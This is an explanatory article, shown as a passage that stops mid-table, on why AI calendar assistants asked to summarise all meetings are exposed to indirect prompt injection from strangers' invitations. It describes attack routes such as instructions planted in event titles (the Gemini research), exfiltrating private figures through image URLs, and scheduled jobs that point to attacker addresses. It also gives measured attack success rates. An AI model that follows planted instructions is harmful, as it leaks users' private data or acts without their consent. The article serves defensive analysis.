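# Why AI assistants that summarise "all my meetings" are a risk when some of the data comes from unknown senders

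## What an assistant does when asked about all your meetings

An AI calendar assistant is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, connected to software that lets it look up and change calendar entries. The user can ask it in plain words to describe the week's schedule, find a free hour or move an appointment. "Summarise all my meetings" is one of the most ordinary requests, and it is a broad request, meaning one that covers a whole collection instead of particular items. To answer it, the assistant has to read every meeting entry, including those the user has never opened.

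Some of those entries may come from unknown senders, meaning people outside the user's organisation or contacts the user has not dealt with before. Anyone with an email address can send an invitation, and under some calendar settings it appears in the calendar before the user has responded. The text of such an invitation is untrusted content, which is any text that someone the user has not chosen to trust could have written or changed. It can contain commands that the assistant carries out or falsehoods that it repeats. Both problems arise from how the assistant produces its answer.

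### From request to answer

A language model on its own produces only text. To reach a calendar, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs for it. Many assistants get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside services. According to Google's *MCP Reference*, an MCP server connects the service to the AI application and translates the service's responses into a format the application can use.

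Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists nine tools that Google's calendar server offers. Some only read data, by listing calendars and fetching or searching events. Others create, change and delete events or respond to invitations. The server gives the assistant the same permissions as the user. Anthropic's *Google Calendar MCP Server*, which connects Claude to Google calendars, can create, update and delete as well as list and search.

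Suppose the user types "Summarise all my meetings". The software adds this request to the context, which is all the text the model receives, including its instructions and any retrieved data. The model then writes a tool call, which is structured text with a tool's name and settings. The software recognises the call and runs the tool.

The natural tool for this request is `list_events`. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the model should set a start or end time only if the user asked for one. Without them the call covers the next seven days, so a request for "all my meetings" may return only a week of them. The tool returns up to 100 events per page by default, although Google recommends pages of 10, and a longer list takes further calls. The model can narrow the call by date, event type or search words, which can match a guest. There is no setting for who organised an event or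 whether the user has accepted it. The retrieval scope of the request is the set of events the assistant fetches and the fields it fetches within each event.

The software adds the result to the context, so the titles, descriptions and guest lists are in the same text as the user's question. The model then writes either the summary or another tool call, perhaps for the next page of events or for a document that an event links to. If it writes a call, the software runs it and adds that result too, and this repeats until the model writes an answer. The same process therefore produces both the sentences that the user reads and the commands that the software runs, and anything in the context can affect either.

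Bigger products divide the work among several agents. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes Google's Gemini assistant as it stood in early 2025. One model, the orchestrator, planned a series of tasks and gave each to a specialised agent, such as the one for the calendar or the one for smart-home devices. Each agent passed back only its output, not its working context. When the user asked about upcoming events, however, that output could include the text of the invitations, so a stranger's words still reached the orchestrator. They also stayed in its context, because the conversation served as the assistant's short-term memory. An invitation title read out a minute earlier was still there when the user said "thank you" or asked for something else.

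### What an event contains and who writes it

Inviting a person to an event puts a copy of it on that person's calendar. The invitee can accept or reject the invitation and, Google notes, make some changes to the copy, such as giving it another colour or adding a reminder. The organiser still controls the event itself. *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)* (Daboo, 2009), the internet standard for exchanging invitations between calendar systems, gives the organiser complete control over the event, while attendees report whether they are coming and can suggest changes.

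The table below follows Google's *Events*, the technical description of an entry in Google Calendar. Outlook events have much the same fields, though Microsoft calls the title the "subject" and the description the "body".

| Field | What it holds | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Free text | The organiser |
| Time | Start, end and any repetition | The organiser |
| Organiser | An email address and a display name | The organiser's account or mail software; a forger can put in someone else's details |
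| Attendees | Addresses and names, with each person's response and an optional comment | The organiser, and by default other guests, can add people; each attendee writes their own response and comment |
| Location | Free text | The organiser |
| Description | Free text, which may include HTML, the code that formats web pages | The organiser |
| Attachments | Up to 25 links, each with a title | The organiser adds the links; anyone with editing rights can change the file behind a link |

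By default, guests cannot modify an event, but the organiser can allow them to. They could then also rewrite the title or description.

Several of these fields can hold more text than their names suggest. A location can be a street address or a paragraph, and video call entries have a field for joining notes that can hold 2,048 characters and may include HTML. Through attendee comments, an outsider can add text to an event that a colleague organised. For attachments, the calendar tool returns only the link and title, so the assistant sees the file's contents only if it has another tool that can open it.

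An event can also change after the user has accepted it. The iTIP standard lets the organiser send updates, and it requires a new revision number when the time or status changes. A change to the description requires a new number only if the organiser judges that the change could affect who will attend. The text that the assistant reads today may therefore differ from the invitation that the user checked last week. The organiser field also doesn't prove who wrote an event. Daboo warns that someone other than the organiser can send attendees a message that alters or cancels an existing event.

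The assistant receives some evidence about where each event came from. The result includes the organiser's name and address, a marker for events the user organised, and each attendee's response, which shows whether the user has answered. No field records whether the user has ever dealt with the organiser.

### A week of 20 events

Suppose Nadia, who manages office leases for a mid-sized company, asks her assistant on Monday morning to summarise all her meetings. The assistant fetches the 20 events in her calendar for the week.

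- Fourteen come from colleagues. They include team meetings, a budget review and a planning session whose description gives the highest rent that the company will pay for a new office.
- Four come from outsiders she knows: the company's lawyer, its current landlord, an insurance broker and a former colleague.
- Two come from strangers. One offers a software demonstration. The other has the title "Lease renewal: final terms", and its organiser is a person Nadia has never heard of.

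With Google's default page size, all 20 events arrive in a single result. At the recommended size of 10, the assistant makes two calls and ends up with the same text in its context. Colleagues organised 14 of the events, strangers organised two, and other people outside the company organised four. If Nadia has chosen to trust her colleagues, the text they wrote is trusted and the strangers' text is not. Whether to trust the text in the other four events is up to her. She may be content to rely on the lawyer's descriptions but less so on the landlord's, since the two sides are negotiating. Counting organisers gives only a rough measure of how much of the text is untrusted, because an outside guest could also have left a comment on one of the colleagues' events.

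### Indirect prompt injection

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart, and many of the best-known security failures happen when it does not. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a command in SQL, a database query language, into a form that asks for a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the query and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes an earlier case, in which the telephone network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, and people could operate the switches by whistling the right tones. This stopped working when a system introduced in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel.

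A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts a likely next token from all the tokens so far. It receives the developer's instructions, Nadia's request and the description of the stranger's lease meeting as a single sequence. Nothing in that sequence enforces a difference between the parts the model should obey and the parts it should only report on.

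*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates the result with a recruitment system. Its developers instruct a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then add each candidate's CV as data. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. If the model does so, it has treated part of the data as an instruction. The candidate needed no access to the system beyond submitting a CV for it to read.

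This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an assistant will read, so that it acts on them as if the user had given them. The word "indirect" separates it from cases in which the attacker types to the model directly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one name for both, but the distinction is important for a calendar assistant because the user is the victim and has typed nothing unusual.

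Models often ignore planted instructions, and developers can make that more likely by marking which parts of the context are data or by training the model to prioritise its real instructions. David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever rule out prompt injection as completely as programmers can rule out SQL injection. The article recommends thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", after an old computer security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has none. Nadia's assistant fits this description well because it can open her calendar and also reads text written by strangers, who cannot open it themselves.

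In its setup guide, Google advises users to avoid asking an AI application to process events from unverified sources, because hidden instructions in them could let an attacker "modify, steal, or delete your data". Nadia cannot follow that advice and ask about all her meetings unless she first goes through the calendar herself to find the two events the assistant should not read.

### Two kinds of harm

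According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, attackers' aims include running tools without authorisation, collecting and sending out protected data, and manipulating a model's reasoning or output. These amount to two harms for the person who asked for a summary.

One danger is that the assistant does something the user did not ask for, such as deleting the budget review, accepting an invitation or moving a meeting. It might also exfiltrate private data, which means sending it to someone who should not have it. In Nadia's case the obvious target is the rent ceiling, which is in the context alongside the strangers' text. The possible damage depends on the tools available. An assistant that can also send email or open files lets an attacker do more than one that can only read a calendar.

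The other harm is that the assistant tells the user something false. A planted instruction can cause this, for instance by getting the model to leave a meeting out of the summary, but an attacker doesn't need one. The stranger's invitation is titled "Lease renewal: final terms". If the summary lists "final terms for the lease renewal" among the week's business, it repeats a claim that nobody at the company has checked. The model has still done what Nadia asked, because it reported what the calendar contains.

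An assistant can be protected against taking unwanted actions and still pass on false information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, which takes one tool call to read the calendar and another to write the email. If the software fixes both calls and the boss's address before the model reads any events, text planted in the calendar can't add a third call or redirect the message. It can still change what the email says, so the email the user requested may give the boss a false schedule.

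## How a stranger's text reaches the calendar

Most invitations from outside an organisation arrive by email. The organiser's calendar program puts the title, time, guest list and description into a block of calendar data, the same kind found in an .ics file, and emails it to each guest. The iMIP standard, a companion to iTIP, defines how email carries this data. The guest's mail system detects the block and can create an event from it without any action from the guest.

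The early entry lets the guest see the proposed time beside the day's other commitments and holds the slot until they answer. The stranger's text is already in the calendar when the guest accepts, so accepting only changes their recorded response. That text may be long, because email programs often copy the message's body and attachments into the event, according to *ICS phishing*, a guide from Sublime Security, which sells email protection. An assistant with access only to the calendar may therefore still receive what a stranger wrote in an email.

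### Google Calendar's three settings

Google lets users decide which invitations become events automatically. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three options:

| Setting | Invitation from a known sender | Invitation from an unknown sender |
|---|---|---|
| From everyone | Appears on the calendar at once | Appears on the calendar at once |
| Only if the sender is known | Appears on the calendar at once | Stays in email until the user approves it |
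| When I respond to the invitation in email | Stays in email until the user responds | Stays in email until the user responds |

A sender is known if they are in the user's contacts, belong to the same organisation or have interacted with the user before. According to *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page from the scheduling software company Calendly, the middle setting shows a grey banner on invitations from anyone else. The banner warns that the sender is unknown and that the event is not on the calendar yet. To add the event, the recipient clicks "I know the sender" and then accepts.

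If Nadia had chosen this setting before the two strangers sent their invitations, and had approved neither, her calendar would hold 18 events this week instead of 20. Choosing it now would not remove the two events, because the change affects only new invitations. Other people may also be able to see an invitation that Nadia's calendar doesn't show, because Google lets users who share their calendars choose whether people who can view event details also see invitations awaiting approval.

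The stricter setting is a nuisance for people who often meet someone for the first time. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, announced that Brown University was making it the default and expected the most affected staff to be those who manage other people's calendars or schedule with outside contacts. The article suggests a mail filter that labels outside invitations so that users don't miss them. Nadia, who has to meet prospective landlords, might need such a filter.

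Google also warns that the setting "might reveal to senders that they aren't in your contacts". An attacker could use this to learn which of several addresses a target already treats as known. Cal Poly Humboldt's *Preventing Spam and Phishing in Google Calendar* (2026) advises staff and students to report unwanted invitations as spam rather than decline them, because declining shows the sender that the account is active.

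### Which setting is the default

Google's instructions for users don't state which invitations Calendar shows by default, and other sources disagree. The evidence is strongest for organisational accounts. When Google introduced the known-sender option in 2022, it told administrators that the default was to show invitations from everyone (*Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*). This was still the default in August 2026, according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, which summarises an update Google began releasing that month.

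The update lets administrators decide which of the three options their users may choose, so a company can now rule out "From everyone" altogether. Previously, according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*, an administrator could set a default for the organisation, but any user could override it. Brown could therefore only change the default and urge people to keep it.

Personal accounts have no administrator, and the evidence about them is less direct. The consumer technology site Techlicious reported in June 2026 that Google Calendar, by default, adds invitations from people the user has never dealt with. In CyberGuy's *Don’t be so quick to click that Google calendar invite*, a Google spokesperson recommends that users enable the stricter option, which suggests that it is off by default.

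Calendly's help page, updated in September 2026, contradicts this. It describes the known-sender setting as the default and does not distinguish between personal and organisational accounts. Calendly wrote the page for customers whose invitations don't appear on other people's calendars, and some of those recipients may have changed the setting themselves or work for an organisation that did. Both kinds of account probably still start with "From everyone", though Google has stated this default only for organisations. Users can check their own setting in Google Calendar under "Event settings".

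### What Outlook does

Microsoft's calendar works in much the same way. Outlook creates the calendar entry while it delivers the email, according to *Strengthening calendar security through enhanced remediation* (nithinnara, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog. The entry is marked as tentative until the user responds. michev.info's *Disabling the AddNewRequestsTentatively option is no longer possible for User/Shared mailboxes* reports that this behaviour is on by default in Microsoft's mail system and that administrators can no longer turn it off for ordinary or shared mailboxes.

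Users have a few controls of their own. In *How to stop outlook 365 automatically adding calendar events from emails*, Sok (2026) asked how to keep spammers' meetings out. A moderator on Microsoft's forum pointed to an option in classic Outlook, the older Windows program, that stops it from processing meeting requests automatically. However, changing a setting on the user's computer may not keep the text out if the mail server still creates the entry.

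In *Prevent Microsoft 365 meeting invites from automatically appearing in users’ calendars*, AhBAy2335 (2026) wanted an organisation-wide solution. Another forum member suggested a filter that hides unanswered meetings in newer versions of Outlook, but knew of no way to enforce it for everyone. Hiding an event doesn't delete it, so an assistant that fetches events through a tool could still receive it. Neither control separates strangers from people the user knows.

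### The rise in malicious invitations in 2026

Attackers used calendar invitations much more in 2026. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports figures from two email security companies. Check Point counted a few thousand malicious invitation emails in April, more than 118,000 in September, and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Sublime Security recorded a 1,216% increase from July to August, to about 13 times July's volume. Its count for the first half of September was 1,426% higher than for all of August, or about 200 times July's total.

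Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and their figures do not cover the whole internet. Sublime also reports percentages without the starting number, and growth from a small base can look very large. Even so, both report the same steep rise over the same months.

These figures count phishing attacks on people. In the campaigns that Check Point identified, fake meeting invitations led people to an imitation of Microsoft's sign-in page designed to collect their passwords. Sublime described an invitation with a financial lure, sent from a Gmail account, that led to a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. The figures are therefore evidence that strangers can put text into calendars easily and on a large scale, but they don't measure how often that text contains commands for an AI model.

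Text written to fool a person can still cause trouble when an assistant reads it. Techlicious describes a March 2026 campaign in which scammers sent fake receipts for a four-year subscription to the security company Malwarebytes. The calendar event's description gave a phone number to call to dispute the charge. An assistant that summarised the week could repeat the fake charge and the phone number.

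### Why an event can outlast its email

A security product can quarantine a malicious email invitation while the meeting still reaches the calendar. Mark Morris, an engineer at Sublime, told Zorz's readers that this can happen because email and calendars use different protocols. Jeon and Murphy write in *ICS phishing* that whether the meeting gets through depends on the target's calendar settings.

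When an invitation arrives in Outlook, the mail system delivers the message and creates a separate calendar entry with the same links and text. The entry can therefore remain after the security team finds and deletes the message. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its "Hard Delete" action would remove the entry along with the email. The announcement does not extend this to milder actions, such as moving a message to the junk folder. An attacker can restore a deleted entry by resending the invitation, and Hard Delete does not affect events that users added themselves from an .ics file.

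The security company Fortra found a campaign of fake domain renewal notices in which the meeting and its reminders stayed on the victim's calendar unless someone used Hard Delete. Third-party security products may also need extra permission to remove invitations from a calendar. Check Point's *Enhanced Protection for Calendar-Based Attacks in Microsoft 365 Emails* asks customers who installed its product before March 2026 to authorise it again for this purpose.

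Filters may also miss the invitation. Soundharya Bharani Poomalai, a threat analyst at the security company Barracuda, told TechRadar in August 2026 that .ics files often get less inspection than the rest of an email, although their descriptions, locations and organiser details can hide phishing content. Poomalai added that an entry can sit in a calendar for days or weeks before its link becomes relevant, so a single check on delivery is not enough. Instructions planted for an assistant could likewise stay in the calendar until the user asks for a summary.

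### Where "known sender" fails as a test of trust

Google's known-sender setting helps against strangers who send invitations in bulk. It is a weak test of whether an assistant can trust the text, because it only checks for a connection between the user and the sender. A known sender may be dishonest, someone else may be using the account, or the text may have come from a third person.

A very slight connection to the user can make a sender count as known. Google includes anyone the user has previously interacted with, and Techlicious takes this to mean anyone the user has ever emailed. On that reading, if Nadia replies "no, thank you" to the company offering the software demonstration, its next invitation goes straight onto her calendar. To undo a mistaken click on "I know the sender", a user has to find the address in a list called "Other contacts" and delete it. Belonging to the same organisation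 can also be enough, as at Brown, where everyone with a university address counts as known.

Attackers can also take over a real contact's account. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes attackers who imitate a login process and capture both the password and the session cookie, which keeps the user signed in. With the cookie they can get past multi-factor authentication, the extra check many accounts require after the password. Someone who did this to Nadia's landlord could invite her to a meeting from the landlord's own address. The invitation would pass the known-sender test, and Nadia would have good reason to expect one. Many of the fake invitations in Check Point's count were meant to steal Microsoft passwords, so one successful invitation can give attackers an account from which to send more.

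Email authentication lets receiving mail systems check whether a message really came from the domain it claims. This catches many forgeries but doesn't show whether the domain's owner is honest. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a password-stealing campaign that targeted tens of thousands of users, mostly in the United States. The attackers used legitimate email services to send fully authenticated messages from domains they controlled.

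Authentication also doesn't prove who organised the meeting. An invitation names a sender in the email and an organiser in the calendar data, and the two can differ. The iMIP standard allows for this because guests may forward invitations. Under the standard, software should read the organiser from the calendar data, since the email's sender is not a reliable guide. An attacker can therefore send a properly authenticated email from one address, containing an event that names someone else as the organiser. The email's sender details can also be misleading. Dark Reading's *Phishers Spoof Google Calendar Invites in Fast-Spreading, Global Campaign* reports on attackers who altered them so that messages appeared to come through Google Calendar on behalf of a legitimate party.

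Blackcastle's *ICS Phishing*, a guide for security teams, lists a mismatch between the organiser's domain and the sender's as a warning sign. The mismatch doesn't justify rejecting an invitation automatically, because honest forwarding also produces it. The assistant is less able than the mail system to notice the mismatch, because a Google Calendar event has no field for the result of the email checks.

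Forwarding can get a stranger's text past a sender check even when nobody has forged anything. Suppose a colleague forwards Nadia the invitation to the software demonstration and asks whether she wants to go. The invitation would pass a check on the colleague's address but fail one on the organiser's, although the description is the same. The colleague may have read the description closely or only glanced at the title.

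### The inbox and other routes

An invitation that Google keeps off the calendar is still in the user's email. This matters little if the assistant can read only the calendar, but many assistants can search both. Ask Gemini, which Google introduced in its Chat program in August 2026, can gather information from Gmail, Google Drive and the calendar (Google, 2026). If Nadia asked such an assistant about all her meetings, it could find "Lease renewal: final terms" in her inbox and include it, unless the software also filtered items by sender when it retrieved them.

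Blocking a sender is a stronger measure. Google also announced that month that blocking someone in Google Calendar would remove the current event and stop further invitations from that person. This works against someone who keeps sending unwanted invitations, but the first one has to be noticed, and an attacker can switch to another address. Google's fraud advisory describes scammers who register accounts in bulk.

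Outsiders' text can also reach a calendar without an invitation from them:

- Users can subscribe to a calendar published on the web, such as a list of public holidays, and whoever runs its server can then add or change events. BetaNews' *Is your digital calendar putting you at risk?* reports research that found millions of devices syncing daily with calendar servers that attackers were using. The researchers mention AI assistants among the technologies that such attacks can exploit.
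- Gmail and Outlook can create events from emails about flights, hotels and other bookings. In Google's case this is a separate feature, and Techlicious notes that the invitation settings do not affect it.
- Scheduling tools such as Calendly let a stranger book a time with the user. The resulting event can include the stranger's name and anything they typed into the booking form, yet the invitation goes out on behalf of the user. A filter that looks only at the organiser would treat it as the user's own.

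When summarising past meetings, an assistant that can open files may also read the documents those meetings left behind. An outside guest may have written part of the shared notes or supplied an attachment. Transcripts and automatic notes also record what guests say, including anything they say to influence the notes. Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026) lists automatic note-taking in Google Meet, for meetings of three or more people, among the defaults that changed in September 2026. The notes may look like an internal document even when much of their content came from a guest.

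## Why a broad request is riskier than a narrow one

A stranger's invitation affects the assistant only when the assistant reads it. If Nadia asks "When am I seeing the lawyer?", the assistant can search for the lawyer's name and leave the two strangers' invitations unread. If she asks for a summary of all her meetings, it reads both. If she asks for this every week, each summary exposes the assistant to more strangers' events and puts their text in the same context as private details such as the rent ceiling.

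### What a search leaves out

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrieval is the main obstacle for an attacker who plants instructions in a large collection of documents. The paper studies assistants that search by meaning. An embedding model turns the user's question and each document into a list of numbers, and the software compares the lists. The language model receives only the closest matches, so a planted document that ranks too low has no effect.

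The researchers used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one malicious document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Ordinary malicious text never appeared there. Text written to match a particular question reached the top five almost every time in most collections, for as little as $0.21 per question. The attack was harder where many genuine documents closely matched the question. In another test, on real company emails, one planted email led a team of GPT-4o agents to run a program that stole the user's login keys in up to 80% of trials.

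A search therefore protects the user mainly against attackers who can't guess what the user will ask. An attacker doesn't need to guess the exact words. In the researchers' tests, rephrasing the questions reduced retrieval of the planted text by less than 10% in most collections.

When a user asks an assistant to "summarise all my meetings", an attacker doesn't need to guess which meeting the user will ask about. The calendar tool selects events by date, so the attacker only has to pick a time in the coming week. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for guaranteeing that the model would see the malicious text, for instance by putting it in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. For a calendar summary, however, it is realistic to assume that the model will see the text. In the attacks on Gemini by Nassi and colleagues, the user only had to ask something like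 "what are my next events?"

A narrow request can still fetch a stranger's event. An event titled "Lease renewal: final terms" would match a question about the lease, and anyone who knows that Nadia manages office leases could guess she will ask such a question. A stranger could also put the lawyer's name in a title so that a search for the lawyer returns the stranger's event too.

### How small risks add up

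Suppose the assistant reads *k* events from strangers, and each has a chance *q* of carrying an injection that works. The chance that a single event does no harm is 1 − q. If the events are independent, the chance that none of them does harm is (1 − q) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one injection works is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Nadia receives two such events a week. If q is 0.01, her risk is 1 − 0.99^2, or about 2% a week. Over a year she receives 104, and the risk rises to about 65%. The result depends heavily on q:

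| Strangers' events read | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one week) | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 8 (four weeks) | 0.8% | 8% | 34% |
| 104 (one year) | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |

The value of 0.01 is only an illustration. One could estimate q by multiplying the share of strangers' invitations that carry an injection by the attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. The share of invitations that carry an injection is unknown, but researchers have measured success rates many times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't, but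 an attack counted only if they also concealed it.

These rates suggest that 0.01 is high for an ordinary user. Even if 8.5% of attacks succeeded, more than one in ten invitations from strangers would have to carry an injection to reach it. If only one in 100 did, Nadia would face about one attack a year, and her yearly risk would be roughly 0.5% to 8.5% instead of 65%. Better models can reduce that risk further. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

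The risk also depends on what the attacker wants the assistant to do. In one test, Chang and colleagues assumed that the assistant had already retrieved the planted email. An assistant based on GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in every trial, but ran the attacker's program in only 2% of trials.

### When the attacker keeps trying

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't when a determined attacker learns from failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with web content, first used a fixed injection for each of 1,024 tasks, and between 0.49% and 4% succeeded, depending on the model. The test then allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the injection after each failure. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against five other models.

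The formula's estimate can be too low or too high. GPT-5.5 followed 0.49% of the original injections, so the formula predicts that at least one of 64 independent attempts would succeed about 27% of the time. The measured rate was more than twice that. Sonnet 5 followed 2.05% of the original injections, for which the formula predicts 73%, but the measured rate was only 31%. This is likely because on some tasks almost every version of the attack failed, so extra attempts added little.

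Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a document describing the model's tests, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The formula gives a risk above 99% after 24 attempts, but the measured risk was only 78.6% after 200. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

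Nadia would probably notice 64 invitations from one stranger, but an attacker could practise on their own account and send her only the version that worked. They might not need to practise on the model her assistant uses, because in the public competition, attacks that had worked on the most robust models also worked on others between 44% and 81% of the time. Someone targeted this way may be at more risk from one well-tested invitation than from a hundred crude ones, and counting strangers' events would not reveal that risk.

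### Whether a longer list makes each attack stronger

In the formula, q is also the same whether the assistant reads two events or 20. No published experiment seems to have tested this by changing only the number of calendar events. The closest evidence comes from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest where participants wrote emails that tried to make a simulated assistant send a message without authorisation. The user asked for a summary of the two most recent emails at one level and the ten most recent at another.

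The teams that succeeded needed fewer attempts when the assistant read ten emails. The table shows the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success against three defences.

| Defence | Two emails | Ten emails |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that examines the text | 157 | 49 |
| A detector that monitors the model's internal activity | 224 | 129 |
| A second language model that looks for injections | 677 | 225 |

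Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that longer contexts led to more successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the contest. But the position of the attacker's email also differed. It came last when there were two emails and in the middle when there were ten. Teams could also reuse at one level what they had learned at another. The teams' results differed greatly too, which the averages don't show.

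Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, isolated the effect of the amount of harmless text more carefully. They hid an instruction to give a high score in an academic paper and asked a model to review either the abstract, the abstract and two sections, or the full paper. With no defence, the attack's success rate rose only from 92% on the abstract to 98% on the full paper. Against Meta SecAlign 8B, a small model trained to resist injections, it rose from 0% on the abstract to 2% with the two sections added and 78% on the full paper. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer input may dilute the defence or change the influence of the instruction's position, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

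A calendar summary differs from one long document, and larger models may perform better. Still, a developer who tests a defence on one short invitation can't assume it will work on a full week of invitations.

A broad request can also retrieve several planted texts at once. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) reports that an injection worked 10% of the time when a document contained one copy, and up to 50% with more copies. If someone sends Nadia three invitations with the same instruction, asking about the whole week might retrieve all three and make the injection more likely to work, whereas a narrow request might retrieve only one.

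Where the instruction appears can also matter. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put identical instructions in different parts of a coding project. An agent based on GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in documentation files as in code or data files. A calendar event gives an attacker a similar choice of title, location or description, although the best place may differ between models.

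More harmless text might sometimes help the user, at least against falsehoods. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) argues that when a system answers questions from retrieved documents, adding genuine documents may give the model competing evidence if the number of false ones stays the same. Nadia's other 19 events would help in this way only if one of them contained the true terms of the lease. A budget review gives the model no evidence about whether the stranger's "final terms" are real.

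### Private data beside a stranger's instructions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and an assistant that follows them can send the private data out. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

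Nadia's broad request puts the first two in the same context before the assistant has done anything wrong. One level of the LLMail-Inject contest closely resembled her situation. The user asked about a quarterly budget, the assistant retrieved ten emails, and the attacker's email had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from one of the other emails. Of the teams that tried this against GPT-4o-mini, 60% eventually succeeded when a text classifier was the only protection, compared with 17% when all the defences were combined.

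If Nadia asked only about the software demonstration, the assistant would read the stranger's text without the rent ceiling. To reach the rent ceiling, a planted instruction would first have to make the assistant fetch the planning session. The assistant has the tool to do this, so the attack is still possible, but it takes an extra step and the defences get another chance to stop it. Under a rule called the label join, other software should treat a summary of all 20 events as only as trustworthy as the least trusted event.

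Suppose Nadia's company removes the tools for creating, changing and deleting events, so the assistant can only read the calendar and write a summary. It still has access to private data and untrusted content. Whether it can communicate with the outside depends on how the application displays the summary. Willison counts loading an image or giving the user a link as outside communication. An attacker could inject an instruction to include an image whose web address contains the rent ceiling. When the application tried to load the image, it would send the figure to the attacker's server as part of the address. A link would do the same if Nadia clicked it.

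A read-only assistant therefore loses the third capability only if the application shows plain text, loads nothing from outside and connects to no other tool that can send data. Willison warns that MCP makes this easy to get wrong, because users combine tools from different suppliers. A calendar reader that is safe by itself can become dangerous when the user adds a tool that opens web pages. Willison says companies have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is often easier than making the model ignore every planted instruction. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with a single email and exploited such a route.

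The trifecta describes only data theft. Deleting the budget review or giving Nadia a false summary requires no outside connection.

### Briefings that run on a schedule

In most of these examples, the assistant reads the planted text only after the user asks a question. Nassi and colleagues call their calendar attacks "1/2-click" because the user must ask about meetings or emails, but typically checks them several times a day. An assistant scheduled to prepare a briefing every morning doesn't need the question. Each run is a new broad request, and the attacker's invitation only has to be in the calendar when the run starts.

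*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two open-source assistants that run continuously on the owner's behalf. Both can receive messages from outside, store memories and carry out scheduled jobs. An owner who gave one of them access to a calendar could have it summarise the week's meetings at seven each morning, before anyone was there to notice an unexpected tool call.

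A schedule can also make the assistant read the same event repeatedly. If Nadia's daily briefing covers the rest of the week, the assistant reads a Friday meeting five times from Monday to Friday. Models don't always respond to the same text in the same way, so an injection that fails on Monday could work on Wednesday. The five readings aren't independent, so they add less risk than five different attacks with the same chance of success. If the briefing covered only the current day, the assistant would read the meeting once.

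Maloyan and Namiot also describe how a stranger could influence what an assistant runs on a schedule. An attacker emails the owner a tip about a "daily health check" that includes a web address, and the assistant saves the tip in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the assistant to set up the health check from that email. The assistant creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker's web address, and the job keeps running without further action from either person.

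The researchers traced this scenario through an April 2026 version of OpenClaw's code, but they have not yet measured how often it would succeed. The scenario requires the owner to have enabled scheduling and outside connections. OpenClaw treats the job as the owner's request, even though the address in it came from a stranger.

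## Attacks that made calendar assistants leak data or take actions

Since early 2025, researchers have tested these attacks on several commercial assistants. Often, the user only had to ask an ordinary question about their calendar for the assistant to leak private data or take an action they had not requested. The most detailed study is of Google's Gemini.

### Planted event titles in Gemini

Nassi and colleagues attacked three versions of Gemini: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. In the calendar attacks, they sent an invitation with instructions in its title and then, acting as the victim, asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar agent fetched the events and passed their titles to the orchestrator. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, a laptop and less than a day of preparation.

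The paper sorts 14 threats into five classes:

| Class | What the attack does | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's replies during one conversation | Abusive replies, spam, phishing |
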